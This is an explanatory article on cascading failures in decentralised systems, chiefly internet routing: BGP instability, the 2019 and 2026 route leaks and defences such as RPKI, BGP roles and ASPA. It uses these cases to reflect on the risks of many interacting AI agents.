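# Cascading failures in decentralised automated systems, and what they suggest about many interacting AI agents

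## What makes a decentralised system stable or unstable

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, and no central body tells them where to send their traffic. Each network chooses its routes from what its neighbours announce. *BGP super-blunder*, a 2019 news report that the Internet Society republished, describes routes changing around the clock as links open and close, with much of the repair happening without human help. Even cuts to undersea cables rarely cause trouble. *Submarine cable resilience*, a page from the ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, reports more than 170 cable repairs in 2025, over three a week. Yet Levy (2019) reported in *The deep-dive into how Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts...* that on 24 June 2019 faulty routes escaped through one small network and disrupted about 2,400 others over about two hours. Networks trust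 what their neighbours announce, which allowed both the automatic repair of routes and the spread of the faulty ones.

In a decentralised system, the parts make their own decisions using local information, and no controller directs them all. Electronic markets and large parts of cloud computing platforms are examples. Decentralisation is a matter of degree. Nottingham, in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (2023), quotes an early definition by the network engineer Paul Baran, a condition in which "complete reliance upon a single point is not always required", and warns that efforts to decentralise one function often only move the central point elsewhere.

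Groups of AI agents are a newer example. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop of planning, acting through tools and observing the result, with little or no human approval of each step. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, use this loop to distinguish agents from models that only answer a prompt.

A cascade is a failure in which each part that fails or reacts makes further parts fail or react. The event that starts it is the trigger, which is distinct from whatever spreads or sustains the failure. The distinction matters because triggers are often small and common. If an engineer removes one trigger but leaves the spreading mechanism in place, a different trigger will probably start the next cascade.

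### Settling, recovering and containing

"Stable" can mean at least three things here, and a system may have one of these properties and lack the others.

A system settles if its parts, left alone, stop changing their decisions. Two people who meet in a corridor and keep stepping to the same side have not settled. A system recovers if it returns to working after a shock. A motorway has not recovered if the traffic jam remains after the crash is cleared. A system contains a failure if the damage stays local, as when a fire door keeps a fire in one room. These properties are easy to confuse in practice, but a system can have one without the others. A power grid in total blackout has settled, although it has neither contained the failure nor recovered from it.

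Two Baltic Sea cables, one between Sweden and Lithuania and the other between Finland and Germany, broke within about a day of each other in November 2024. In *Does the Internet Route Around Damage?*, Aben compared signal times between fixed measuring stations before and after each break. About 20% of the Swedish–Lithuanian paths slowed, half of them by 10 to 20 milliseconds. About 30% of the Finnish–German paths slowed, most of them by at least 5 milliseconds. Aben judged these delays relatively minor, and data loss did not rise at the time of either break. The delays rose in a single step, which suggests that traffic was taking a longer route. Aben would have expected a gradual rise and more lost data if the surviving cables had been short of capacity. The networks rerouted traffic and kept service running with little disruption, at least on the paths between those stations.

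Containment broke down in June 2019, but not everywhere. Levy found that a simple filter on incoming routes kept the faulty ones out of three large carriers' networks.

### Counting how far a failure spreads

If each failure causes R further failures on average, one initial failure leads to an average of R failures in the next generation, R² in the one after that, and so on. The expected total, including the initial failure, is 1 + R + R² + R³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1. This total is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9.

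Under this formula, the expected number of failures rises steeply as R approaches 1. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a failure, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten. A system can therefore lose most of its safety margin with little visible change in its day-to-day operation.

When R is above 1, each generation of failures is on average larger than the last, and in the model the total grows without bound. Real systems have a finite number of parts, so a real cascade ends when few intact parts remain, when conditions change or when somebody intervenes. Some cascades also die out by chance while they are still small. If R is 1.5 and the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, as counts of independent chance events usually do, about 42% of cascades die out this way, so a handful of harmless incidents is poor evidence that R is below 1.

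This kind of count is a branching process. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) applies it to blackouts and extends it to failures of several types that set each other off. The extension matters wherever a failure can cross from one organisation to another. Take two companies, with invented numbers: each failure causes 0.2 further failures in the company where it happens and 0.9 in the other. An engineer at either company who counts only the in-house effects measures 0.2 and sees nothing to worry about. Each failure in fact causes 1.1 more, and the cascade can run away. (In the general case the deciding number is the largest eigenvalue of the table of averages, which is the factor by which the whole cascade eventually grows from one generation to the next.)

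People can also estimate R from records. In *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) used 14 years of power-line outages from a large North American utility, 10,942 of them automatic disconnections. They grouped these by time alone. A gap of an hour or more started a new cascade, and within a cascade a gap of more than a minute started a new generation. This gave 6,687 cascades, 84% of which stopped at the first generation. R was 0.28, which means about 1.4 outages in total for every initial one.

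That average combines two very different values of R, 0.55 in cascades with a weather-related cause and 0.13 in the rest. The same grid was therefore much more fragile in a storm. The average is also a poor guide to the worst days. Spreading roughly doubled the chance that an event would involve more than one outage, but it raised the chance of more than five from 0.2% to 2.7%.

Dobson and colleagues urge caution about the storm figure because a storm can bring down several lines within the hour without any of them affecting the others, and a method based only on timing counts those outages as spread. The records can look nearly the same whether the loss of one line overloads four others or a gale fells trees onto five lines. The two cases need different remedies, so it helps to know the mechanism as well as the number.

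### Three mechanisms

Strategies are correlated when separate actors follow such similar rules or habits that they make the same move at the same time. If every household on a street sets its heating to come on at seven, demand surges even though nobody planned it. Reid and colleagues describe an equivalent in which many AI agents reach the same decision by acting on common signals, without explicit coordination.

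Correlated mistakes are dangerous even when each actor is reliable. If a hundred traders each make a certain mistake on one day in a hundred, and their mistakes are independent, about one of them makes it on a typical day, with little effect on the market. If they all follow the same rule, there are no mistakes for 99 days, and then all of them make the mistake on the hundredth. The average is one mistake a day in both cases, so checking the traders one at a time would not reveal the difference.

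A reinforcing feedback loop is a chain of effects that returns to its starting point and enlarges the original change. For example, diners in a noisy restaurant raise their voices to be heard, which makes the restaurant noisier. The loop gain is the factor by which a disturbance is multiplied on each trip round the loop. As with R, a disturbance fades if the gain is below 1, but if the gain is above 1 it grows until something outside the loop stops it.

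A shared dependency is a component, supplier or data source on which many apparently independent parts rely. For example, rival shops on one street all close when the substation that feeds them fails. Duplication can make these dependencies hard to see from outside. Nottingham gives the example of large cloud and mobile operators, which have strong reasons to keep spare machines and links but generally run them all on one body of software, a narrow range of hardware and a single control system. The spares can take over when a machine breaks, but they don't protect against a fault in the software they all run.

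Shared dependencies and correlated strategies can make many parts fail at the start, before any failure has spread. Feedback increases the number of further failures that each one causes. These mechanisms also combine, because parts that fail together may then all react at the same time and by the same rule.

### Tight coupling, and whether accidents are inevitable

The best-known general theory of such failures grew out of the partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that better training or equipment could not have ruled out the accident. Parts of the plant affected one another quickly and in ways nobody had foreseen, so several small faults combined into a failure the operators could not understand as it happened. Perrow called this a "normal accident" because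 it arose from the ordinary make-up of the system, not because such accidents are frequent.

Later accounts of the theory separate two properties that the 1981 article treats as one. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, define interactive complexity as the potential for unplanned and unexpected interactions between components. Tight coupling means that parts are linked so closely that a change in one rapidly alters the state of others. In the terms used above, tight coupling tends to raise R. It also shortens the time between generations, which is the time people have to act.

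Loose coupling also has a drawback, as Perrow acknowledged. The slack, time and reserves in a loosely coupled system let one part absorb a disturbance while the others carry on, but they also make warnings less likely to get through. In September 1977 a relief valve failed at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by a pressure reading, cut back the emergency cooling. The plant was running at about 9% of capacity and came to no harm. Engineers at the company that had built the reactor wrote memos urging it to warn every plant with the same equipment. The memos were passed around the company, which sent out the warning only after the operators at Three Mile Island had also cut back their emergency cooling.

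Research on "high-reliability organisations" seemed to contradict Perrow. Researchers studied aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams, and concluded that some complex, tightly coupled systems have very few accidents. They credited agreement on safety as a goal, a culture of reliability, learning from near misses, and plenty of backup.

Dulac and colleagues think this evidence supports Perrow. Air traffic control is safe, they argue, because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors with controlled handovers, and they keep aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake before it matters. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay its flights. This argument would be circular if a good safety record counted as proof of loose coupling, because no evidence could then count against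 the theory. The air traffic case avoids this problem, since anyone can inspect the sectors and the distances before knowing the accident rate.

They disagree with Perrow's view that such accidents are inevitable. By their reading, the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, which does add complexity. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. But designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system or decouple its parts. Their position seems stronger than Perrow's, because coupling is largely something that designers choose, usually for speed and efficiency, and they can choose less of it if they are willing to give up some of those benefits.

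### Why the question has become practical

Until recently, most automated parts of such systems followed narrow rules, such as those a router uses to pick a path or a trading program uses to place an order. AI agents take on much wider tasks. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in several industries, describe agents in mid-2026 that write software, arrange bookings, reset passwords and grant access to company systems. Consumers' own agents have also started using other firms' online services as customers. Companies still rarely connect agents to one another on purpose, but agents working for different people already interact through the calendars, documents and code those people share.

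The November 2025 article *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a fictional failure in 2028. A fault at one cloud provider prompts agents at many companies to order replacement servers from other providers, whose own agents mistake the surge in orders for an attack and lock customers out. Each agent does what its owner wanted. The story combines all three mechanisms in one plausible sequence, but it is not evidence that such a failure will happen.

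Real evidence has to come mostly from older systems, where the choice of cases can mislead because investigators write long reports about disasters and almost none about the shocks that a system absorbed. Mauldin (2025), in *You've Read About Submarine Cable Breaks. Now Read About the Repairs*, explains that most cable faults never become news because companies spread their traffic over several cables, and when one breaks the rest carry the load. Dobson and colleagues insist on counting short cascades because they are usually the successes, in which no customer loses power.

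If someone studied only the power-line cascades that began with one outage and reached ten or more, their estimate of R would be at least 0.9, whatever the grid was like. This is because nine of the outages in a cascade of ten followed from others. The full record gives 0.28. Detailed accounts of famous failures can show how a cascade works, often minute by minute, but estimating how often cascades happen also requires records of uneventful days.

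Uneventful days can also be misleading. The Baltic measurements show that the region's networks had enough spare capacity to cope with the loss of two cables but, as Aben points out, not what would have happened if a third had failed.

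## Internet routing: when independent choices never settle

The internet's networks, including those that rerouted traffic around the broken Baltic cables, exchange routes using a shared set of rules called the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). In practice, BGP nearly always settles on a usable set of routes, but the protocol doesn't guarantee this.

### How a network picks a route

A network here is a collection of machines and links run by one organisation, such as an internet provider, a company or a university. Each network is responsible for one or more blocks of addresses, called prefixes. The prefix 192.0.2.0/24, for example, covers the 256 addresses from 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255.

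A network announces its prefixes to its neighbours. A neighbour that uses the route adds its own number to the list of networks on it, and may announce the longer route to its own neighbours. If the route stops working, the neighbour sends them a withdrawal. A network ignores any announcement that already lists its own number, because that route would send traffic in a circle.

A network often receives several routes to the same prefix. It picks the one its own policy ranks highest, and compares the number of networks along each route only to break a tie. The policy is private and can be based on price, speed or anything else. The network then announces only the route it picked, and only to the neighbours it selects. Its choice therefore affects which routes its neighbours can choose from, and when it switches, it may withdraw a route that one of them was using.

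### Three networks that cannot all be satisfied

Three networks, A, B and C, stand in a ring, in that order clockwise. Each has a link to the other two and a direct link to a fourth network, D, which holds the destination. Each would rather reach D through its clockwise neighbour's direct link than through its own, perhaps because its own is slow. So A's first choice is A–B–D and its second is A–D. Griffin and Wilfong (1999), in *An Analysis of BGP Convergence Properties*, named this arrangement BAD GADGET. (Their ring runs counter-clockwise, which makes no difference.)

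Suppose all three start on their direct links and A is the first to update.

| Step | What happens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | direct | direct | direct |
| 1 | A moves to its first choice | via B | direct | direct |
| 2 | B moves to its first choice | via B | via C | direct |
| 3 | A–B–D no longer exists, so A goes back | direct | via C | direct |
| 4 | C moves to its first choice | direct | via C | via A |
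| 5 | B–C–D no longer exists, so B goes back | direct | direct | via A |
| 6 | A moves to its first choice | via B | direct | via A |
| 7 | C–A–D no longer exists, so C goes back | via B | direct | direct |

After step 7, the networks are in the same state as after step 1, and the cycle can repeat for ever. From step 1 onwards, each change gives exactly one other network a reason to change. The loop gain is therefore 1, and the disturbance neither grows nor fades.

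Updating in a different order would not help, because no stable arrangement exists. In a stable arrangement, each network would use its indirect route if its clockwise neighbour used a direct one, and its direct route otherwise. Direct and indirect routes would therefore have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with three networks or any other odd number. A ring of four networks can alternate, and has two stable arrangements.

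No equipment has failed here and no engineer has made a mistake. Each policy would work perfectly well if the other two were different.

Two networks that each prefer to route through the other are much less of a problem. This arrangement, which Griffin and Wilfong called DISAGREE, has two stable outcomes, and in each one a different network gets the route it prefers. The pair can oscillate if both always switch at the same moment, but they settle as soon as one updates alone.

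### Why nobody can simply check in advance

Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002) put the question in a general form in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*. Their model consists of a map of networks and, for each network, a ranked list of the paths it would accept to a given destination. A solution is an equilibrium in which every network has the best path available to it, given the paths its neighbours have. It need not be the best arrangement for the networks as a whole.

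Deciding whether a solution exists is NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to check by seeing whether any network would switch routes. But no known method can quickly find a solution, or show that none exists, in every case.

The proof encodes a logic puzzle in routing policies. A DISAGREE pair has two stable states, so it can represent a statement that is either true or false. A version of BAD GADGET represents each condition in the puzzle and can settle only if that condition is met. The whole system therefore has a stable routing exactly when the puzzle has an answer, and solving puzzles of this type is a standard example of a hard problem.

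This result is about the worst case, and the policies real networks use may be far easier to analyse. But in practice, many networks don't publish their policies, so nobody has the full list to check.

A check would also apply only to the network as it was that day. In an example that Griffin and Wilfong called SURPRISE, three networks all reach a popular website through a fourth, high-quality network, and the routing is stable. Each of the three has a backup plan for losing its own link to the fourth network. One plan is out of date because its overworked administrators have not yet accounted for a faster link. Then the link between the fourth network and the website fails, which none of the three had planned for. They all switch to their backup plans, which together form a BAD GADGET. The failed link triggers the oscillation, but the mechanism that sustains it was already present in the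 unused backup policies.

### The business rules that make routing settle

If checking is impractical, the alternative is to limit the policies that networks use. Gao and Rexford (2001), in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, found limits that are loose enough to live with and that most networks had reasons to follow anyway. They start from two common kinds of contract. A customer pays a provider to connect it to the rest of the internet, while two peers carry traffic between their respective customers without charging each other. There are three conditions:

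- A network prefers any route through a customer to any route through a peer or provider.
- A network tells its customers about all its routes, but tells its peers and providers only about its own prefixes and its customers' routes.
- No chain of customers and providers leads back to its starting point, so no network is indirectly its own provider.

Money accounts for most of this. A network doesn't have to pay its customers to carry traffic, so it has a reason to send traffic through them. It has no reason to carry traffic between two of its providers, since neither would pay it to. Route leaks often breach this second condition. Cycles are unlikely because networks usually buy from larger ones. For example, a city network buys from a regional one, which buys from a national one, and the national network has no reason to buy from the city network.

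To prove that these conditions are enough, Gao and Rexford have the networks choose routes in a convenient order. The first stage works upwards from customers to providers, which is possible only because there are no cycles. By the time a network's turn comes, its customers have already chosen their own customer routes, if they have any, and those are the only learned routes they may pass up to it. If the network receives any routes from its customers, it picks the best one. No route it later receives from a peer or provider can displace that choice, because it ranks all such routes lower.

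The second stage works down from providers to customers, through the networks that still have no customer route. These choices are also final. When each network chooses, its providers have already settled, and each of its peers either settled in the first stage or has only a route that it may not pass on to that network.

Real networks update in no fixed sequence, but they still settle on the same routes. Once all the networks before it in the order have settled, a network needs only one more update to settle for good, so the whole system settles as long as every network keeps updating from time to time. The guarantee also holds after the loss of any link or network, which was not true of SURPRISE.

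The conditions rule out BAD GADGET. Suppose D is a paying customer of A, B and C. A's direct route is then a customer route, so A may prefer the route through B only if B is also its customer. Likewise, C must be B's customer and A must be C's, but the conditions forbid such a cycle.

Checking for such cycles is easy, even though checking policies in general is not. Gao and Rexford put the internet of spring 2001 at at least 11,500 networks and 30,000 connections, which was small enough for a registry to run the check every time a network changed its providers. The registry would need to know only who buys from whom, so the networks could keep the rest of their policies private.

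They suggested that ordinary business practice "might well explain" why routing had not yet fallen into endless oscillation. They inferred this from networks' incentives and did not survey what networks actually do. Griffin and Wilfong knew of no instability caused by conflicting policies, but Griffin and colleagues later noted that such an oscillation would look just like one caused by a faulty router, so some cases could have gone unrecognised.

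The guarantee also has gaps. Backup links require some cooperation between networks, because a distant network cannot detect that a route crosses one unless the networks along the way label it. A network can also send a neighbour hints about which of several links to use, and some routers compare these hints only between routes from the same neighbour. A single router can then rank one route above a second, the second above a third and the third above the first. Gao and Rexford acknowledged that this too can cause oscillation and that nobody had found a general solution.

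### A stabilising measure that delayed recovery

In the early 1990s, engineers were also dealing with a more ordinary kind of instability. A single faulty line could make a prefix disappear and reappear repeatedly, and every router in the core of the internet had to process each change. Some routers crashed under the load. In 1993 engineers developed route flap damping, which makes a router temporarily ignore a route that changes too often. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, 1998) listed among the method's goals that well-behaved routes should not take longer to settle. RIPE, a forum of European network operators, strongly recommended damping in its early guidance.

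A router with damping keeps a penalty score for each prefix it learns from each neighbour. On Cisco routers, the default settings added 1,000 points for a withdrawal and 500 for a change of route, and the score halved every 15 minutes. The router stopped using a route when its score rose above 2,000 and resumed only when the score fell below 750. A score of 2,000 takes about 21 minutes to fall that far.

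One real change can look like several. *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) gives an example of five networks, all linked to one another, in which only network 1 connects to the destination. When network 1 withdraws its route, the others still have routes they heard from each other, all of which ran through network 1 and no longer work. Network 5 switches to a route through network 2, then to a longer one through 2 and 3, then to one through 3, 4 and 2, and then has none left. An outside network connected only to network 5 receives three changes of route and a withdrawal, which add up to almost 2,500 points. If network 1 comes back a few minutes later, the outside network ignores a working route until about 25 minutes after the withdrawal.

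Mao and colleagues then simulated groups of various sizes, in which network 1 withdrew its route once and announced it again 500 seconds later. In large groups, the route took up to an hour to become usable everywhere with damping and less than 30 seconds without it. Every network in these groups was linked to every other, which is an extreme case, and in a different layout the effect almost vanished once there were more than twelve networks. But on a map of part of the real internet, the average delay was about four minutes with damping and under two seconds without it, although damping took effect in only 11 of 50 runs. The researchers also reproduced the problem on real Cisco and Juniper routers. In one day's records from January 2002, they counted 8,533 sequences of ever-longer routes that could have triggered damping, though they could not tell from the records how often it was triggered.

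Routers that use damping can also disturb one another. In later simulations, Pei, Massey and Zhang (2005) found that damping worked as intended only when a route kept flapping. After only a few flaps, routers started using the route again at different times, and each return was a new change that could add to the penalties at other routers.

Smith and Panigl (2006), in *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations On Route-flap Damping*, reversed operators' earlier advice and recommended against using damping at all, concluding that "the cure has become worse than the disease". They cited a measured case in which one withdrawal had turned into 41 events a few networks away. Routers had also become powerful enough that flapping was no longer a serious burden.

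The advice changed again when better data arrived. *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations on Route Flap Damping* (Bush, Pelsser and colleagues, 2013) reported that 3% of prefixes caused 36% of all updates. The old threshold of 2,000 points cut updates by 47%, but at some point it suppressed 14% of prefixes. A threshold of 6,000 still cut updates by 19% while suppressing only 2.1% of prefixes, and the document recommended at least that level. *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014) brought revised settings into the internet's technical standards, noting that the old ones had penalised sites for being well connected.

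Even well-tuned damping would not fix BAD GADGET. As Griffin and colleagues pointed out, it would only slow the oscillation, because the policies would still conflict.

### Where the stability comes from

Networks that settle can be just as decentralised as A, B and C. If every network chose the route that crossed the fewest other networks, routing would always settle, and each network would still decide for itself. Routing also settles under Gao and Rexford's conditions, which let a network rank its customer routes as it likes. In both cases the networks' separate rankings fit a common order, based on route length in the first and on who pays whom in the second. Without such an order, whether the networks' choices are compatible is a matter of luck.

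BGP does not enforce the commercial order. Networks keep to it mainly because it is profitable, so a change of ownership could end the guarantee even if the protocol and equipment stayed the same. Griffin and colleagues gave the example of a company that runs several networks, which may have no economic reason to apply the rules that independent firms follow with each other.

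## Route leaks: how one network's mistake spreads

The commercial order that keeps routing stable depends on networks sending routes only to the right neighbours. A network that sends them to the wrong ones causes a route leak. *Problem Definition and Classification of BGP Route Leaks* (Sriram, Montgomery and colleagues, 2016) defines a leak as the spread of routing announcements "beyond their intended scope". Most leaks are accidents, and they send traffic along unplanned paths, where it may arrive late, overload a link or be lost.

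Under Gao and Rexford's conditions, a network should pass a route learned from a provider or a peer only to its customers. There are four ways to break this rule, which Sriram and colleagues number as follows:

| | Passed to a provider | Passed to a peer |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned from a provider** | Type 1 | Type 3 |
| **Learned from a peer** | Type 4 | Type 2 |

In a Type 5 leak, a network announces another network's prefix as its own. In a Type 6 leak, it announces prefixes meant only for internal use. As of 2016, Type 6 leaks happened several times in some weeks, each involving hundreds or thousands of prefixes, but the networks responsible usually withdrew them quickly.

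### Why other networks use a leaked route

Type 1 leaks often succeed because networks prefer routes from their customers, a preference that normally helps routing settle. The second provider therefore picks the leaked route, even though the customer that leaked it may be far too small to carry the traffic.

Leaked routes attract even more traffic if they cover smaller blocks of addresses. Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for many other businesses, announces the prefix 104.20.0.0/20. The "/20" means that the first 20 of an address's 32 bits are fixed, so the prefix covers 4,096 addresses, from 104.20.0.0 to 104.20.15.255. Suppose another network announces the two halves separately:

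- 104.20.0.0/21 covers 104.20.0.0 to 104.20.7.255.
- 104.20.8.0/21 covers 104.20.8.0 to 104.20.15.255.

A router with traffic for 104.20.9.7 now has two matching entries, the original /20 and the second /21. Routers always follow the more specific entry, here the /21. A network's policy can't prevent this once it has accepted both routes, because the policy only ranks routes to the same prefix, and a /20 and a /21 are different prefixes. The router will therefore choose a /21 from the other side of the world over a /20 from a direct link to Cloudflare. In 2019, Levy found that a leak of this kind had disrupted Telecom Italia's traffic to Cloudflare, although the two networks were directly connected.

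### 24 June 2019

DQE Communications, an internet provider in Pennsylvania, used a route optimiser, a program that splits prefixes so that a network can steer traffic for each part separately. The split routes should never have left DQE's network, but DQE sent them to a customer, the steel company Allegheny Technologies, which passed them to its other provider, Verizon. Verizon accepted them and spread them across the internet.

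The leak began at 10:34:25 UTC. Levy lists times for 20 of the leaked Cloudflare prefixes, and 16 appeared within the first 13 seconds. DQE and Allegheny are each known to have passed the routes to one network, but at least 20 networks took them directly from Verizon. The leak became serious when it reached Verizon, which has many neighbours. The average number of further failures per network would hide this difference between networks.

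The leak affected about 2,400 networks, including those of Amazon and the hosting company Linode. Their traffic was diverted towards DQE and Allegheny, which had far too little capacity. BGP announcements carry no information about congestion, so other routers kept sending traffic to the overloaded links. At the worst point Cloudflare lost about 15% of its global traffic, according to its same-day account, republished by the Internet Society as *How Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts of the Internet*. The leak involved only IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems, because Allegheny didn't use the newer IPv6, so phones that try both systems may have stayed connected.

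It was early morning in Pennsylvania, and Cloudflare's engineers had trouble reaching anyone at DQE or Verizon. They eventually got through to someone at DQE who could stop the announcements to Allegheny, and the last leaked route disappeared at 12:38:54. Verizon had still not replied more than eight hours after the leak began.

Job Snijders, an engineer at the carrier NTT, called the incident a "cascading catastrophic failure" in a news report republished by the Internet Society. It was a cascade in the sense used here because each network that accepted the routes led its neighbours to change theirs. But no reinforcing feedback loop kept it going, and routing returned to normal once DQE withdrew the routes.

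### The missing filters

Any of several precautions would have stopped the leak or greatly reduced it:

- **DQE** could have attached a standard label, NO_EXPORT, which instructs the receiving network not to pass a route on.
- **Allegheny** could have announced only its own addresses to Verizon. Levy found just one prefix registered to it.
- **Verizon** could have limited the number of prefixes it would accept from Allegheny, or checked them against public registries of who may announce what. It could also have rejected the split prefixes because Cloudflare had signed a record forbidding them.
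- **Other large carriers** could have checked the path, as AT&T, NTT and Telia did. The largest carriers all connect directly to one another. If one of them offers a route that has already passed through another, something has gone wrong.

Cloudflare, which was itself harmed by the leak, blamed Verizon's missing filters on "sloppiness or laziness" and argued that they would have cost nothing. That is probably an understatement, since somebody has to keep filter lists up to date. On the mailing list of NANOG (2019), a group of North American network operators, one engineer agreed that Verizon was at fault but thought the optimiser and the steel company deserved more of the criticism.

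Much of the harm was to companies that had done nothing wrong and could do little about it. Cloudflare had signed its prefixes, but this protected it only where other networks checked the signatures. Verizon had some reason to filter, since its own users suffered too. But a provider that filters its customers' routes does all the work and shares the benefit with everyone else, which may be why Verizon had neglected it. AT&T had a stronger incentive because its filters kept its own users' traffic flowing.

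### 22 January 2026

Cloudflare caused a leak of its own less than seven years later. Herdes and Strickx (2026), in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026*, explain that engineers wanted to stop announcing the addresses of a data centre in Bogotá from a router in Miami. Traffic for Bogotá no longer needed to pass through Miami, so they deleted the list of Bogotá prefixes from the router's export rules. In outline, each rule changed like this:

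- **Before:** announce a route if it is internal *and* its prefix is on the Bogotá list.
- **After:** announce a route if it is internal.

The engineers meant to announce fewer routes, but deleting one of two conditions made the rule match more of them. On this router, "internal" meant any route learned from another Cloudflare router, including routes that Cloudflare had originally received from its peers. The Miami router therefore started announcing every IPv6 prefix that Cloudflare shared across its internal network. For example, it announced Meta's routes to Lumen, one of Cloudflare's providers, which made this a Type 4 leak.

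| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:52 | Engineers merge the change into the automation code |
| 20:25 | The automation runs on one Miami router, and the leak begins |
| 20:40 | The network team starts investigating the unexpected announcements |
| 20:50 | An operator reverses the change by hand and pauses the automation, ending the leak |
| 21:47 | Engineers remove the change from the code |
| 22:40 | The automation resumes on the router |

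The extra traffic congested Cloudflare's link between Miami and Atlanta, so some customers' traffic slowed and some of it was lost. The router's firewall accepted traffic only for Cloudflare and its customers and discarded the rest, about 12 gigabits per second at the peak.

Automation made this mistake larger because one edit loosened nine export rules at once. But the automation had run on only one router, and the people who noticed the fault could fix it themselves, which they did within ten minutes of starting to investigate. In 2019, the victims had to find a stranger at another company to fix the fault. Cloudflare had a very similar outage in 2020. After the 2026 leak, it began adding rules that explicitly reject routes from peers and providers, and automatic checks for empty conditions.

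Telia, now called Arelion, had blocked the 2019 leak, but public records show that it passed on some of the Meta routes in 2026. Its path filter from 2019 would not have blocked them, because it checked for a second giant carrier further along the path, and the path through Lumen, Cloudflare and Meta contained only one.

### What each defence can catch

A **prefix limit** shuts down the connection to a neighbour that announces too many prefixes. It can stop a large leak but not a small one, and it also cuts off the neighbour's legitimate routes.

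**Registry filters** check whether a neighbour may announce a given prefix, but not whether the route took a sensible path. On 2 January 2026, CANTV, Venezuela's state-run internet provider, passed routes from one of its providers to another. The routes led to a CANTV customer whose addresses CANTV was entitled to announce. Herdes suggests in *A closer look at a BGP anomaly in Venezuela* that CANTV was checking prefixes against a list without checking where each route had come from.

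**Origin validation** relies on the RPKI, a public system in which the holder of a prefix signs a record of which network may originate it and the smallest block of it that may be announced. Cloudflare's records allowed nothing smaller than a /20, so the /21s leaked in 2019 failed validation. But validation checks only the prefix and the network at the start of the path, so the Meta and CANTV leaks would have passed because their origins were genuine.

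On 15 August 2026, 68.5% of the 1,068,404 IPv4 prefixes in the *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026) from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, had a valid record. Part of the recent growth came from China, where coverage rose from 4% to 81% within a few months, according to the network-monitoring company Kentik. Fewer networks check the records. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026) cites measurements in which only 12.3% of networks had full protection and 36.2% did not check the records at all. Mistakes in the records can also cause failures. Kentik reports that North Korea cut itself off from the internet by misconfiguring a record for its own four prefixes.

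**BGP roles**, defined in the RFC 9234 standard, let the routers at each end of a connection declare whether they are customer, provider or peer. Routers then mark any route that should travel only to customers as "Only to Customer". A router that follows the standard won't send a marked route to a provider or peer, even if its export policy would allow it. This would have stopped the Miami router from offering Meta's routes to Lumen.

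Few networks use roles so far. Cloudflare's *BGP Role model* found only 67 directly connected networks that set the mark during three months in 2026. The researchers also announced test prefixes with the mark attached, and found that it had disappeared from 33.1% of the IPv4 paths they recorded. Most of these paths ran through Arelion or GTT, two large carriers. Both had been removing marks because malformed ones had previously made distant routers drop their connections, but this precaution also weakened the defence against route leaks. Arelion began preserving the mark soon after the researchers contacted it, but GTT was still removing it in August.

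**ASPA** lets each network publish a signed list of its providers in the RPKI. When a router receives a route from a customer, it checks that each step of the path, starting from the origin, goes from a network to one of its listed providers. If a network has published a list and the next network on the path isn't on it, the router can reject the route. If a network has published no list, the router doesn't reject the route because of that step.

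A list from Meta would have exposed the January 2026 leak if Lumen had checked it. In 2019, the missing lists were those of DQE and the large carriers that supplied it. A list from Cloudflare would not have helped, because the first step, from Cloudflare to its own provider, was legitimate and the false steps came later.

By 16 November 2026, 4,136 networks had published lists, according to Zhang's *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them* (2026). That is about 5% of all networks. At the end of 2025, 556 had done so, according to APNIC's *rpkis 2025 year in review* (2026). But nine of the 15 networks that appeared most often as providers in these lists, including Lumen, had not published their own.

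Networks have barely begun checking paths against provider lists. In June, *ASPA RPKI BGP Path Verification* (Bruijnzeels, 2026) listed only three router programs that supported the check, with Cisco's version still in testing. Of about 700,000 paths leading to networks that had declared no providers, 93.7% included no other network with a provider list. Bruijnzeels also describes a false alarm in which a working route failed the check because two networks had left a third off their lists. They considered it a peer, but it was acting as their provider for IPv6.

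| Defence | Could it have stopped June 2019? | Could it have stopped January 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix limit | Yes, at Verizon | Only if set close to Cloudflare's usual number of routes |
| Registry filter | Yes, at Verizon | Yes, if neighbours kept accurate lists |
| Origin validation | Yes, because the prefixes were too small | No, because the origins were genuine |
| BGP roles | Yes, if DQE and Allegheny used them | Yes, on Cloudflare's own router |
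| ASPA | Yes, if DQE published a list and Verizon checked | Yes, if Meta published a list and Lumen checked |

### Watching from outside

Anyone can study these leaks because two public projects, RIPE's Routing Information Service (RIS) and RouteViews, run route collectors around the world. A collector receives routes from networks that volunteer to share them and records every change but carries no traffic. Zhang's November data came from 72 collectors. Leak detectors such as Cloudflare Radar search routing data for paths that break the customers-only rule.

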